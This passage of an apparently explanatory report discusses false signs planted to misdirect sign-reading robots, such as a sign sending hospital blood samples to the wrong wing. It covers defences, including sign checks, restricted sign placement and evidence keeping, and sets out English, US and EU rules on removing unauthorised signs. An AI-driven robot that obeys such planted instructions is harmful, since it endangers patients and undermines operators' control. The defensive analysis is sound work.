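Robots that read signs could do some of the inspecting by comparing each sign with the list and sending the facilities team a picture of anything new, whether or not they follow the sign. If one pass in 20, on average, led staff to remove the false sign, the expected total would fall to about four. Unlike most of the other defences, this one improves with traffic, because each extra robot also checks the signs. The drawback is that staff would also receive pictures of every harmless new poster.

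Controlling who may put up signs makes both kinds of inspection easier. A hospital could allow only its facilities team to post directions, and keep other notices on boards that robots ignore. It could also mount direction signs high on the wall or hang them from the ceiling, and have robots follow only the signs in those places. An attacker could still put a sign there, but would probably need a ladder and a convincing reason for using it.

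### Who may take the object down

Inside a building, the owner can normally remove an unauthorised notice from the walls. A company whose robots visit the building usually cannot assume it has the same right, and its staff may not know whether the notice is official. Its contract with the owner should therefore name someone to call and set a time limit for responding.

On public roads, the law tends to give the power to remove signs to the authority in charge of the road. In England, section 132 of the Highways Act 1980 allows but does not require the highway authority to remove signs fixed without permission to the road surface, or to trees and structures on the highway. In the United States, the federal manual on traffic signs calls unauthorised signs on highway land a public nuisance and recommends removing them. Neither text gives a delivery company permission to remove them.

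Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to build control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. A false sign that made a robot drive into somebody would seem to be covered. A sign that sent blood samples to the wrong wing is a less obvious case, because the robot's own movements would remain safe.

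Whoever removes the object should photograph it in place first and keep it. The sign's position and height help operators work out which robots could have read it, and the wording lets them search stored camera images for other copies. If a cleaner throws the sign away, the robots stop going wrong, but the operators may never learn what misled them.
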